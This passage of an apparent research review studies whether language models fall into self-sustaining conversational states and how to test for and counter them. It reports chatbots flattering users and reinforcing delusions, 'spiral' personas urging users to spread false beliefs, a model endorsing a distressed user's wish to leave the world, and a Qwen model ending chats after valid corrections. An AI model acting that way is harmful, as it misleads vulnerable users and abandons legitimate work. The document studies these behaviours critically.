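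The software around the model also affects the results. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, using both the programming interface that researchers normally use and the ordinary ChatGPT interface, and got very different results from the two. In the ordinary interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o. When Kirgis and colleagues retested the programming interface two months later, the model's behaviour had reversed.

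DelusionEval replays real conversations instead of inventing users, but the user's next message was a reply to the original chatbot, not to the model under test. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on these conversations, 50.3% of its replies showed delusion-related behaviour, compared with 86.2% of the original replies. They expected a fall because they had chosen conversations with harmful replies, some of which would have been unusually bad by chance. But the replay also left out any system prompt or memory from the original chats, so it may underestimate how often the product behaved this way.

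### The "spiral" personas of 2025

In 2025, many users of GPT-4o reported that a distinct personality had "awakened" in their chatbot. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes what these personas had in common. They wrote about recursion, consciousness and "the Spiral", a symbol of unity and growth. They signed messages with emoji and alchemical symbols, especially triangles, and often called their self-awareness "the Flame". The user and the persona sometimes called themselves a "dyad" and published manifestos together.

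Lopez collected the cases by hand from hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. The pattern hardly appeared before January 2025, became much more common at the start of April and declined in August, when OpenAI briefly retired GPT-4o. The rise came before the late-April update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy, so Lopez suspects an earlier update, from 27 March. Users also credited a memory feature released on 10 April.

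This is a useful record of what people posted, but it can't show how many users had such experiences. People with a dramatic story are more likely to post, and Lopez found few full transcripts. Lopez also lists drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as predictors, but had no comparison group of other GPT-4o users.

The similarities between personas are the best evidence for a common attractor. Lopez believes many of the themes arose independently, and bases this partly on users' complaints that others had stolen their ideas. But the same communities shared what Lopez calls "seeds", prompts for awakening a persona, so some of the similarity must come from copying. Some personas opposed the Spiral, apparently because their users did.

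Lopez considers Claude's "spiritual bliss" to be the same phenomenon. Both involve mystical talk about consciousness, but few of Anthropic's transcripts contained the spiral emoji, and Claude reached the bliss state without a user. The two patterns could be alike because both models learned from similar texts.

The term "parasitic" is also disputed. Lopez uses it because most of the personas seemed to reinforce false beliefs and encourage users to spread them, though not necessarily deliberately. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* replied that people who believe a chatbot is sentient may be trying to help it out of misguided altruism. On this view, the text spreads because of what users believe, so studying the text alone will miss the cause. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, discusses what the comparison with parasites would predict and acknowledges that the comparison is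 imperfect.

### How a persona returns in a new chat

Many users wanted to keep their persona after a conversation ended. They saved descriptions of its character, which Lopez calls "spores", and pasted them into new chats, sometimes with a different company's model. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality. The text described her as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The participant pasted it into several conversations and kept revising it, and the chatbot claimed that the text had caused "emergent behavior".

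None of this requires a lasting change in the model, because the pasted text, or a memory feature's notes about the persona, becomes part of the new context. The model's weights are the same as in every other user's chats, though it may seem to the user that the same being has returned.

Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half of them produced a similar persona. This shows that a seed can evoke the style without a long relationship with the user. It doesn't show that the style would last without the seed, so this may be a temporary prompting effect that users renew each time they paste the seed in.

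The loop can still grow from one chat to the next, because the user edits the text, saves the replies they like and becomes more convinced that the persona is real. The user's files and beliefs or the product's memory carry the loop into the next chat. Lopez reports that many of the manifestos were meant to enter the training data of future models. If that worked, the weights of those models would contain a trace of the persona, and the persona could appear for people who had never seen the text.

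## Which tests separate an attractor from a one-off prompting effect?

A chat full of spirals and sacred flames reads much the same whether a pasted prompt, the user or the model's own replies keep it going. To tell these causes apart, researchers need a measurement that gives a different result for each. Two recent papers measure how often a behaviour continues from one reply to the next and whether drift settles at a steady level, but both measurements can suggest an attractor where there is none.

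### Does one refusal lead to the next?

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, tracked refusals, sycophancy and hallucination, counting any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. They put questions from six datasets to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, running 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model and dataset. A program marked whether each reply showed the behaviour being tracked, mostly by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The researchers checked 900 replies by hand and found that about 6.5% of the labels were wrong.

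They then estimated how often the behaviour continued if the previous reply had shown it, and how often it stayed absent if the previous reply had not. The sum of these two probabilities is called the trace:

trace = P(present next, if present now) + P(absent next, if absent now)

If a model refuses 70% of requests whatever it did last time, the probability of a refusal after a refusal is 0.7, the probability of an answer after an answer is 0.3, and the trace is their sum, 1. A trace above 1 means replies tend to resemble the ones before them. The table shows the averages for the three models, first with similar questions next to each other and then with the questions shuffled.

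| Behaviour | Dataset | Similar questions together | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 |
| Refusal | Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Sycophancy | User is right but full of doubt | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Sycophancy | User is wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Hallucination | Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Hallucination | TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 |

When similar questions are placed together, the mean trace is 1.31. Refusal persists most, followed by sycophancy, which persists only slightly more than hallucination. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces between 0.99 and 1.40, but the researchers tested them only on sycophancy and hallucination.

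Even the refusal figures describe an effect that fades quickly. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model might reasonably refuse, a refusal followed a refusal 90% of the time, and a non-refusal followed a non-refusal 67% of the time. The trace is 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. If only the previous reply matters, then:

next chance of refusal = 0.33 + 0.57 × current chance of refusal

| Previous reply | 1 reply later | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Settles near |
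|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90% | 84% | 81% | 79% | 78% | 77% |
| Did not refuse | 33% | 52% | 63% | 69% | 72% | 77% |

Each reply multiplies the gap between the two rows by 0.57, so after five replies 6% of the original difference is left. Both rows end up near 77%. This is fading carryover, where every start leads to the same endpoint, and it resembles the weak feedback in the first section's toy model. Two lasting states would need a trace close to 2. With a trace of 1.96, for example, the effect of the starting state would take about 17 replies to halve.

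The influence may last somewhat longer than this calculation implies, because Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back also mattered a little. We can also learn little from their conversations about different starts, because every refusal conversation opened with a ready-made example in which the model refused.

### Were the questions doing the work?

The order of the questions could produce persistence even in a model with no memory, because Simhi and colleagues arranged each dataset so that similar questions were next to each other. For example, a dataset might contain five requests for help with explosives, followed by five requests for mild insults. A model that judges each request separately might refuse the first five and answer the rest. A refusal would then be followed by another refusal in 4 of 5 cases, and an answer would always be followed by another answer.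 These two rates, 0.8 and 1, add up to a trace of 1.8.

Shuffling the questions cut the mean trace from 1.31 to 1.06, removing about four-fifths of the apparent carryover. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover depends on a coherent conversation. They may be right, but we would also expect this result if runs of similar questions had caused most of the effect.

The obvious check is to ask each question alone in a new chat and see how much of the pattern remains, but the paper doesn't include one. Its nearest substitute compares Llama's answers to the same question after a reply that showed the behaviour and after one that didn't. The two probabilities now summed to between 1.03 and 1.20, depending on the dataset. (The paper's labels for them appear to be swapped, which doesn't affect the sum.) So some carryover remains when the question stays the same, but it is much weaker. The SORRY-Bench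 figure, 1.17, would leave only about 3% of the starting difference after two replies.

Simhi and colleagues also looked for persistence inside the models. They averaged the activations at the first token of each answer, separately for answers with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angles ranged from 34° to 67° for refusal and from 6° to 14° for hallucination. Larger angles went with larger traces across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean both measures ranked the combinations identically. They call this a "geometric trap".

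The shuffled conversations are evidence against the idea that the angle itself traps the model. Shuffling nearly eliminated the persistence but barely changed most of the angles. Llama's angle on SORRY-Bench, for example, was 67° with similar questions grouped together and 69° after shuffling. A large angle probably shows that the model represents refusing and answering very differently, which is unsurprising at the first token, where "I'm sorry" and an ordinary answer already diverge.

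### Does drift settle at a steady level?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) studied whether models keep moving further from their instructions as a conversation goes on. At each turn, they compared a model's next-token probabilities with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

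In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while new instructions pushed it towards a chatty style. In another, models played customers with fixed goals, such as changing a flight. Over eight to ten turns, the divergence went up and down but did not keep rising. This is evidence against runaway drift in short conversations. Dongre and colleagues go further and propose that a restoring force pulls the model back to an equilibrium.

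To estimate that equilibrium, they fitted a straight line:

change in divergence by the next turn = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, the divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low. The estimated equilibrium is −a/b, the divergence at which the predicted change is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B on the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the estimated equilibrium was about 20.4.

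But a negative slope can appear without a restoring force. The average roll of a die is 3.5. After a six, the next roll is on average 2.5 lower, and after a one it is on average 2.5 higher. The expected change is 3.5 minus the current roll, so a is 3.5, b is −1 and the "equilibrium" is 3.5. Each roll is independent of the last, so nothing pulls the die back. The same holds for any random noise around a fixed average.

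| Model | b, no reminders | b, with reminders | Equilibrium, no reminders | Equilibrium, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | −1.25 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | −1.01 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | −2.44 | 20.4 | 17.6 |

Three of the six slopes are within 0.05 of −1, the value expected from independent noise. If a disturbance faded gradually over several turns, the slope would lie between −1 and 0, because part of each deviation would carry over. A slope of −2.44 would make the equilibrium unstable, because each deviation would lead to one 1.44 times as large on the other side. That figure more likely results from too little data. All the published rank correlations are values that could come from seven data points, which would correspond to the seven changes between eight turns. With so few points, even a random walk, which has no restoring force,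 usually gives a negative slope.

### What the reminders changed

Dongre and colleagues also restated the goal twice during some conversations. In the customer task, these reminders lowered average divergence by 6–12% for the three models and raised a judge model's ratings from about 2.8 to 3.4 on a 5-point scale. In the rewriting task, they lowered the estimated equilibrium for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B but slightly raised it for Llama 3.1 70B. In some of the customer conversations, drift resumed after the reminders.

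Reminders seem to help modestly, but they don't test for an attractor. A reminder stays in the context, so the model is always under its influence. A one-off prompting effect would also change the model's behaviour while the prompt is in the context.

The paper offers a mathematical bound to explain why reminders work:

distance from equilibrium at turn t ≤ λᵗ × starting distance + (ε − δ)/(1 − λ)

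Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, ε is the largest possible random push and δ is the average strength of the reminders. The bound fails in the long run if the reminders are stronger than the noise. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1 and δ = 2, the last term is −2 and the first term shrinks towards zero, so the distance would eventually have to be negative. The paper says that reminders lower the equilibrium in this same case. Its derivation limits only how far the divergence can rise above the equilibrium, but the paper applies this limit to the distance in either direction.

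The divergence figures are also hard to interpret. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same outcomes, but GPT-4.1, Llama and Qwen split text into different tokens. For example, "lighthouse" may be one token in one model and two in another. Dongre and colleagues do not explain how they matched the vocabularies. They also describe GPT-4.1's divergence from itself as below 0.05, but their fit puts its equilibrium at 1.8.

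### A procedure for testing an attractor

Watching a conversation settle cannot show what keeps it there. A better test changes one part of the conversation and follows what the model does next. Researchers should decide beforehand which replies count as showing the pattern, and then:

1. Start from openings that differ in subject, tone and task, and run each opening several times.
2. Wait until the pattern has settled, disturb it for a few turns, then stop and let the conversation continue.
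3. Delete the message that seems to have triggered the pattern, but keep the later turns.
4. Replace the model's own earlier replies with neutral ones, but keep the other speaker's messages.
5. Run neutral conversations of the same length.
6. Continue the conversation with a different partner, such as another model or a plain script.
7. Have several judges rate the replies, without showing them the replies before and after.

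The last step protects the other tests from disagreement between judges and from judges letting their view of one reply affect their rating of the next, but it doesn't itself distinguish between explanations.

### Disturbing a conversation and letting go

A test that disturbs a conversation needs an undisturbed control, because sampled conversations diverge even without a disturbance. In Kaplanski's loops, two runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time with no inserted text. With an inserted passage, the figure levelled off near 67%. The passage therefore accounted for at most about 32 percentage points, roughly half of the apparent effect.

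Results also depend on when the model's state is measured. Kaplanski recorded which cluster a loop had jumped to at the moment of the insertion, then checked whether it was still there at step 30. When loops kept their full history, 51% were still in that cluster after a 1,500-token passage, but only 32% after a 2,000-token passage. About half of this unexpected drop arose because the inserted passage made up most of the text at the moment of insertion. Running the loops for another 50 steps shrank the drop by 73%, and what remained could have been chance. Researchers should therefore let the model write a few replies before they record its new state, and continue well beyond the point where the conversation seems to have settled.

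A test should also not count the inserted text as the model's response. In loops where each new text replaced the last, overwriting the text with Kaplanski's passage naturally changed the state almost every time. When the model instead read the passage and wrote the next text itself, the state changed 12–32% of the time.

Shnaidman's tests of agreement after pressure are the closest chat equivalent to a disturbance-and-release test. The main results came from multiple-choice questions, though, and exploratory tests with free-form answers gave weaker results that varied more between models.

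### Replacing the model's own replies

A behaviour that sustains itself most likely does so through the replies the model has already written, and several studies have tried removing them. These studies build on *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 models on six kinds of task. Performance was 39% lower on average when the user revealed the instructions bit by bit over several turns than when the models received everything at once. Models that went wrong tended not to recover.

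In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), leaving the model's past replies out of the context partly restored its performance on such step-by-step maths problems. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports a related pattern. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated most final answers as sticking strongly to the previous answer, about equally often whether the earlier conversation was good or bad. This fits copying better than weighing evidence, since a model that weighed its earlier answers should keep more of the good ones.

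Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, carried out the replacement most carefully. They took completed step-by-step conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, kept the user messages, changed every earlier model reply to "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

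The average change was small, but some kinds of task showed large gains and others large losses. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on programming, perhaps because the deleted replies contained useful drafts. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its own replies. So a model's earlier replies influence what it does later, but that influence isn't always harmful.

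Shorter context does not explain the effect. In 264 conversations, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.068, nearly the same as the 0.069 rise with the short replacements. A test of style would need more varied replacements, because a model that has just read "Acknowledged" two hundred times may start repeating it.

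They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the one-message version. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each, so some would have improved by chance. When they repeated 60 of the strongest replacements, 28% did not give the same kind of result all three times, even with sampling randomness set to zero. Rerunning the same conversations with nothing replaced would show how much of the improvement was due to chance.

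These experiments measure correct answers, while most claims about attractors are about a style or theme. But the method would work just as well for measuring emoji use, flattery or talk of cosmic unity.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | One-off prompting effect | Partner-driven style | Fading carryover | Attractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied starts | Appears only when the trigger is present | Appears with partners who invite it | Appears briefly, then dies out | Many different starts lead to it |
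| Disturbance, then release | Returns if the trigger still has influence | Returns only if the partner resumes the style | Does not build up again | Builds up again, unless the disturbance was too large |
| Trigger deleted, later turns kept | Stops | Continues while the partner invites it | Fades over a few turns | Continues |
| Model's own replies replaced | Continues | Continues | Stops | Stops, at least at first |
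| Neutral conversation of the same length | Does not appear | Does not appear | Does not appear | Appears only if neutral starts are in the basin |
| Different partner | Continues | Changes with the partner | Fades at about the same rate | Continues, if the model alone sustains it |

No single test is enough. A model that returns to verse after an interruption may be in an attractor, or it may be following an instruction that is still in the system prompt. Deleting the instruction separates these two cases. If the verse continues, replacing the model's earlier poems with other text shows whether those poems were sustaining it.

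Replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral ones also distinguishes an attractor from the model's default behaviour, which would pass the tests of varied starts, disturbance and deletion. A self-sustaining pattern should weaken after the replacement. It might build up again if the neutral replies left the conversation inside the attractor's basin, so researchers need to check the first few replies after the replacement as well as the last.

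A style that two speakers sustain together will fail the partner test, even though it may be an attractor of the conversation. Researchers can check for this by keeping the same pair and replacing one speaker's messages at a time.

### A disturbance test with invented numbers

Suppose a model sometimes starts speaking in proverbs. Researchers collect 300 conversations where this has happened by turn 20, delete the message that seems to have set it off, and randomly divide the conversations into three groups of 100. From turn 21 to turn 23, two groups get plain questions about train times. After that, every group gets the same scripted remarks, such as "Go on".

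In one of the disturbed groups, right after turn 23, the researchers also replace all the earlier proverb-filled replies with plain ones of the same length. A further 100 neutral conversations serve as a comparison. The table shows the percentage of replies that contain a proverb. All these numbers are invented.

| Group | Turn 20 | Turn 23 | Turn 26 | Turn 30 | Turn 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
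| Undisturbed | 90 | 91 | 89 | 90 | 90 |
| Disturbed, then released | 90 | 20 | 48 | 74 | 86 |
| Disturbed, own replies replaced | 90 | 20 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Neutral conversations | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

To measure the recovery, we can compare the disturbed group with both the neutral and the undisturbed conversations:

recovery = (disturbed − neutral)/(undisturbed − neutral)

The result rises from (20 − 10)/(91 − 10), or 12%, at turn 23 to (86 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 95%, by turn 40. The proverbs came back even though the trigger was gone and the partner's remarks did not prompt them, which rules out a one-off prompting effect and a partner-driven style. It also rules out fading carryover, which would not have increased again. The proverbs did not return in the group with replaced replies, so the model's own earlier proverbs must have been sustaining the pattern.

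If the second group had stayed near 10% after turn 23, the earlier proverbs would have been fading carryover or an effect of the trigger. If the third group had also recovered, the cause would have been something other than the model's replies, such as a system prompt. And if the neutral conversations had also climbed to 90%, speaking in proverbs would have been this model's usual behaviour in long chats.

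The 86% average at turn 40 could mean that every conversation recovered most of the way, or that 95 recovered completely while 5 moved into plain speech and stayed there. If a boundary separates two basins, we would expect the second result, and we would also expect a longer interruption to leave more conversations in plain speech. Researchers should therefore look at individual runs and try disturbances of several sizes.

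### How do the main studies compare?

This table sets the main studies against the procedure.

| Study and pattern | Supports an attractor | Counts against it, or is inconclusive | Main test not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: bliss state | Some very different starts led to it | About 87% of audits had not reached it by turn 50 | Disturbance and release |
| *models have some pretty funny attractor states*: endings of open chats | Roughly consistent endings from five openings | The openings were much alike, and a reader's comment raised doubts about one system prompt | Disturbance and release |
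| Ko and Geiping: debate endings | Similar endings across seeds and with neutral roles | Endings on different topics drew together for only 3 of 8 models | Disturbance and release |
| Wang and colleagues: alternating paraphrases | Many starting sentences; survived a change of model each round | Repeated edits weakened the cycle | A single disturbance, then release |
| Kaplanski: recursive loops | With limited context, about 64% stayed in or returned to their cluster after a 400-token passage | With full history, most stayed away after a long passage, but it was still in the context | Replacement of the model's own text |
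| Shnaidman: agreement under pressure | Outlasted the pressure; absent after neutral chats | Vanished when the pressure turns were gone | Separate replacement of the user's claims and the model's replies |
| Lu and colleagues: persona drift | Similar drift with three simulated users | The latest message predicted the model's position well but its change in position poorly | Systematic changes of subject |
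| Soligo and colleagues: Gemma's distress | Distressed text often led to more distress within a reply | In a separate study, a neutral message almost ended the visible frustration | Replacement of the model's earlier replies |
| Simhi and colleagues: refusal and other behaviours | Slight carryover with the question held fixed | Mostly disappeared after shuffling | Each question alone |
| Dongre and colleagues: divergence from GPT-4.1 | Did not keep growing | The slopes could come from noise | Disturbance and release |
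| Li and colleagues: task performance | The model's own replies changed later results | They helped in some tasks and harmed in others | The same replacement with a style or theme |

Some measurements could not have shown that an attractor was absent. For example, no model could have failed Ko and Geiping's basin separation score at its published threshold.

The alternating paraphrases give the best evidence that runs from different starting points converge, but a paraphrasing loop is much simpler than a chat. Among the chat studies, Shnaidman's experiment has the strongest controls, but it ends after one answer.

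None of these studies ran both tests: disturbing a settled style and then removing the disturbance, and replacing the model's own replies. Even the first test has not been run on the bliss state and the other endings of self-play, which are the most famous candidates for attractors. It would not be hard to change the subject for a few turns after the conversation had settled, then let the two copies talk for another 30 turns or more.

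## How can a model be kept out of an unwanted state or brought back?

Developers and users can edit the text in a model's context, steer its activations or change its weights through training. Editing the context moves the conversation to a different state. Steering changes how the model responds to its context only while the steering is applied, and training changes that response permanently.

### Forbidding the pattern

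The simplest remedy is to tell the model to stop. In the MATS survey, GPT-5.2 kept turning open-ended chat into procedures, so the author wrote a system prompt with nine rules against this. The rules banned frameworks, protocols, version numbers and decision trees, among other things, and the prompt told the model to talk like a person.

Two copies with this prompt began by discussing why busy days can feel unsatisfying. By turn 22, they had built a branching decision procedure in which one asked the other to pick one of three worries and a type of work, and promised a ten-minute task to match the choices. The conversation ended with rules for writing a paragraph, which required a concrete noun in the second sentence and banned words such as "maybe".

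The rules seem to have blocked some forms of the pattern without removing the underlying tendency. They may even have slightly encouraged it by keeping a list of protocols and frameworks in the context. However, this evidence comes from only one conversation.

Adding a concrete topic helped more. With the same rules and an instruction to talk about climbing, the copies stayed on climbing, and three runs gave similar results. Without the rules, a conversation about climbing had ended with the copies repeating two lines about gym grades. Even with the rules, though, the copies discussed climbing as if they were diagnosing a machine. One exchange describes a climber whose body starts to swing, whose feet lose their grip and whose hand begins to slip, and a copy calls the swing "the first domino". Because this manner persisted despite both a ban and a change of topic, it looks more like a default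 than a state that earlier replies sustain.

### Giving one copy the user's role

In the survey, having one copy of a model play a human user was expected to keep the conversation more normal. Grok escalated anyway, as described earlier. Two copies of Claude drifted into inventive goodbyes. The one playing the user exchanged hearts with the other, remarked that it hadn't known AIs could send hugs, and narrated closing its laptop.

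The copy of the model playing the user had the same tendencies as its partner and had to keep replying, whereas a real user would have ended the conversation. These runs therefore don't show that people would fail to break the pattern.

A different setting did not prevent it either. Claude copies placed in threads modelled on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, turned to consciousness after turn 20. Consciousness is one of the most popular subjects on the real forum, so the material may have prompted the theme.

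### Cutting the history

Starting a new conversation removes everything that could sustain a pattern, except stored memories and the model's own tendencies. It was the only remedy that worked for every model in Shnaidman's tests of agreement under pressure. But it also removes information that the user still needs.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* compares this with milder cuts. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered messages from real conversations after seeing different amounts of the history. GPT-5 then judged each answer against the one the same model wrote after seeing all of it.

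| What the model could read | Quality compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | Often better |
| Latest exchange and the new message | Often as good |
| User's messages only | Slightly worse |
| New message only | Much worse |

Short histories are often enough because 36.4% of the users' messages made sense without any earlier text. Summaries also shortened the typical answer by about a quarter, since the models repeated less of what they had already written. In one example, a user asked for code that grouped data by one method, then asked to switch to another. When the model's earlier reply was in the context, it carried over a setting from the first method and introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code without that reply.

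These cuts also reduce computation, but the experiment measured answer quality and didn't test whether a style persisted. A one-sentence summary of a mystical reply may still mention cosmic unity, and the user's own messages may contain the same theme. In long coding sessions, Ding and colleagues found that automatic summaries did not restore the model's usual manner.

Cutting single replies to keep the useful history is harder, because most replies make little difference and the developer has to find the ones that affected the outcome. When Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly, an average of 57.6% of the replacements left the final score unchanged.

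### Adding a correction

Ding and colleagues also inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens just before their test questions, reminding the model that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences and showing it a bare one-line answer. Nearly every model then scored close to the maximum for assistant-like answers.

This success is less impressive than it sounds because the questions were about things like the model's favourite programming language, and the scoring treated a denial of preferences as assistant-like, so the reminder nearly supplied the answer. Models that had hardly drifted also rose to the maximum score. On four other formatting tasks, the exchange improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but so did a placebo exchange that did not mention the model's character. Still, one short prompt outweighed the effect of a long session, which is evidence that the drifted style was easy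 to leave.

A correction may work better if it names the behaviour that has changed. Leins and colleagues found that repeating the whole description of a student persona reduced the rate of drift away from it by 35–38%. The reduction was 87% when a separate model compared the student's recent symptoms with the intended ones and wrote a tailored instruction.

The monitoring model received scores for the same symptoms that the researchers used to measure success, which gave it an advantage. Each instruction applied to only one reply, but each scored segment contained only two of the student's replies. Much of the improvement may therefore be the instruction's immediate effect, and the persona might fade again once the monitoring stopped.

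### Changing the subject

Changing the subject can help bring a model back from an unwanted state, without special software. After Qwen had played a criminal, asking it for ordinary explanations moved it back towards its usual character. In a separate study, a neutral message almost ended visible frustration. These recoveries suggest that some states models drift into are easy to leave.

But someone has to change the subject, and a user who thinks they have discovered a secret theory of physics is unlikely to do so. The model could raise another subject itself, but by then its replies may be as focused on the theory as the user's messages are.

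### Letting the model leave

Copies of Claude Opus 4 that could end their conversation usually did so before the bliss state began. Leaving early avoids the state, but it doesn't show that the model's tendency to enter it has weakened.

The products use this option much more narrowly. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) describes ending a chat as a last resort for persistent abuse or harmful requests. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly because it was uncertain about the models' welfare. Claude can also end a chat when the user asks it to. The user can then start a new chat or edit an earlier message, which removes the later turns from the context. A reporter for The Decoder tried to trigger the feature, but the model kept chatting (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*).

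Anthropic tells Claude not to use the feature when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. That makes sense, because abandoning a person in crisis could be dangerous, but it also means the feature can't help in some of the conversations where drift does the most damage.

A broader option to leave would interrupt many legitimate conversations. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models three ways to leave: a software tool, a special phrase, or a separate question asking whether they wanted to continue. On real transcripts, models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method. The researchers estimated a range of 0.06–7% after adjusting for false alarms and for the transcripts having been written by other models.

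Abuse and harmful requests prompted some of these exits, while role-play and corrections from users prompted others. In some cases, a Qwen model acknowledged that a user's correction was right, expressed doubt about its ability to give accurate information, and ended the conversation. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had instructions to end conversations at signs of confrontation, and users complained that it did so too often.

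### Capping the activations

Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which leaves the conversation's text alone. At every token, the software checks the model's position on the Assistant Axis and raises it if it is too low:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v is (1, 0) and τ is 5. Activations of (3, 5) have a position of 3, which is 2 too low, so the formula changes them to (5, 5). Activations of (7, 5) stay the same. In both cases the second number, which might represent the subject of the conversation, doesn't change.

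To choose τ, the researchers measured positions in 912,000 samples of the models acting as themselves or playing roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and found that the 25th, which they say is roughly the default assistant's average position, gave the best balance between safety and ability. Since the default assistant is near the top of the axis, the percentile is presumably counted from the top. If so, the cap would slightly adjust perhaps half of ordinary assistant replies and most role-play replies.

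Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B (layers 46 to 53) and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B (layers 56 to 71). These settings reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in tests on 1,100 combinations of a harmful role and a harmful question. They caused no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

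Without capping, these prompts produced harmful replies 65.3–88.5% of the time across the three models in the study. A 60% cut would still leave 26–35% of replies harmful. The researchers chose the settings based on results from these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts.

The evidence about gradual drift comes from a few replayed conversations. In one, a user became convinced that they were uncovering a new kind of mind, despite their family's worries. The uncapped Qwen encouraged the belief, while the capped version replied more sceptically and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, the uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped Llama's reply identified signs of serious distress and suggested connecting with other people.

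Each replay kept the user's messages fixed, so it can't show how a real user would respond to the capped model. A user who received doubt instead of praise might calm down, argue harder or switch to another chatbot. The replays also applied the cap throughout, which tests whether it prevents drift but not whether it can bring back a model that has already drifted.

In a rescue test, researchers would let the model drift, turn on the cap for several turns and then turn it off. If the model drifted again, the earlier text still in its context would probably be the cause. If it stayed in its usual character, the replies it wrote under the cap might have been enough to keep it there.

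Capping requires access to the model's activations, so users of a closed commercial model cannot apply it themselves. Lu and colleagues did not test reasoning models or leading commercial models, and they describe using capping in real products as an open challenge.

### Watching individual traits

The Assistant Axis reduces a model's character to one number, so a flattering reply and a poetic one might have the same position. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure separate traits such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts with a plain-language description of a trait and compares activations from replies that show it with activations from replies that don't:

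persona vector = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Developers can use this vector, like the Assistant Axis, to score new replies and to steer the model. Lu and colleagues report that persona vectors can also detect changes in character caused by further training.

A developer could use these scores to watch for drift and intervene only when a trait's score has risen for several turns. This would leave most conversations alone, unlike a cap that acts on many ordinary replies. The developer would still have to decide which changes are unwanted, because a high score for emotional language may be appropriate when a user is grieving.

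*PERSONA* (2026) describes a system that adjusts a model's personality before every reply. It has ten vectors, one for each end of five personality dimensions, such as outgoing versus solitary. For each dimension, the system predicts an adjustment between −2 and 2, ignores small ones and adds the rest as one combined vector while the model writes. The adjustments are meant to suit the context, not to keep the personality constant. In a conversation that is becoming more emotional, such a system could counter the drift, or it could follow the user and speed it up.

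### Training the pattern away

Training can make it harder to enter an unwanted state without making it easier to leave. The toy model of feedback from the first section shows how. Let p be the chance that a reply shows an unwanted style, with:

next p = 1/(1 + exp(c − 8p))

A higher c means the model is less inclined towards the style. The earlier example used c = 4. As before, these numbers are invented.

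| c | Normal state | Threshold | Unwanted state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.00 | None | None |

When training raises c from 4 to 5, a conversation needs a much larger push to enter the unwanted state, but one already at 0.90 stays there. At c = 6, the unwanted state no longer exists, and every conversation returns to normal. Someone who tests only new conversations could easily mistake c = 5 for c = 6.

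Gemma's distress looks like the second case. After Soligo and colleagues trained the model on calm replies, it rarely produced distressed text on its own but often continued text that was already distressed.

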